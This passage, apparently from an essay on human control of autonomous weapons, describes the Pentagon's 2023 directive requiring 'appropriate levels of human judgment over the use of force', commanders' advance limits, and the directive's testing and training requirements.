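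The American military uses a looser standard. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons says that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon. These decisions resemble the limits that people set beforehand in Baum and Laux's account. To make them well, the commander must know how the weapon will behave once nobody is directing it, so the directive also requires realistic testing and training for the people who use it.
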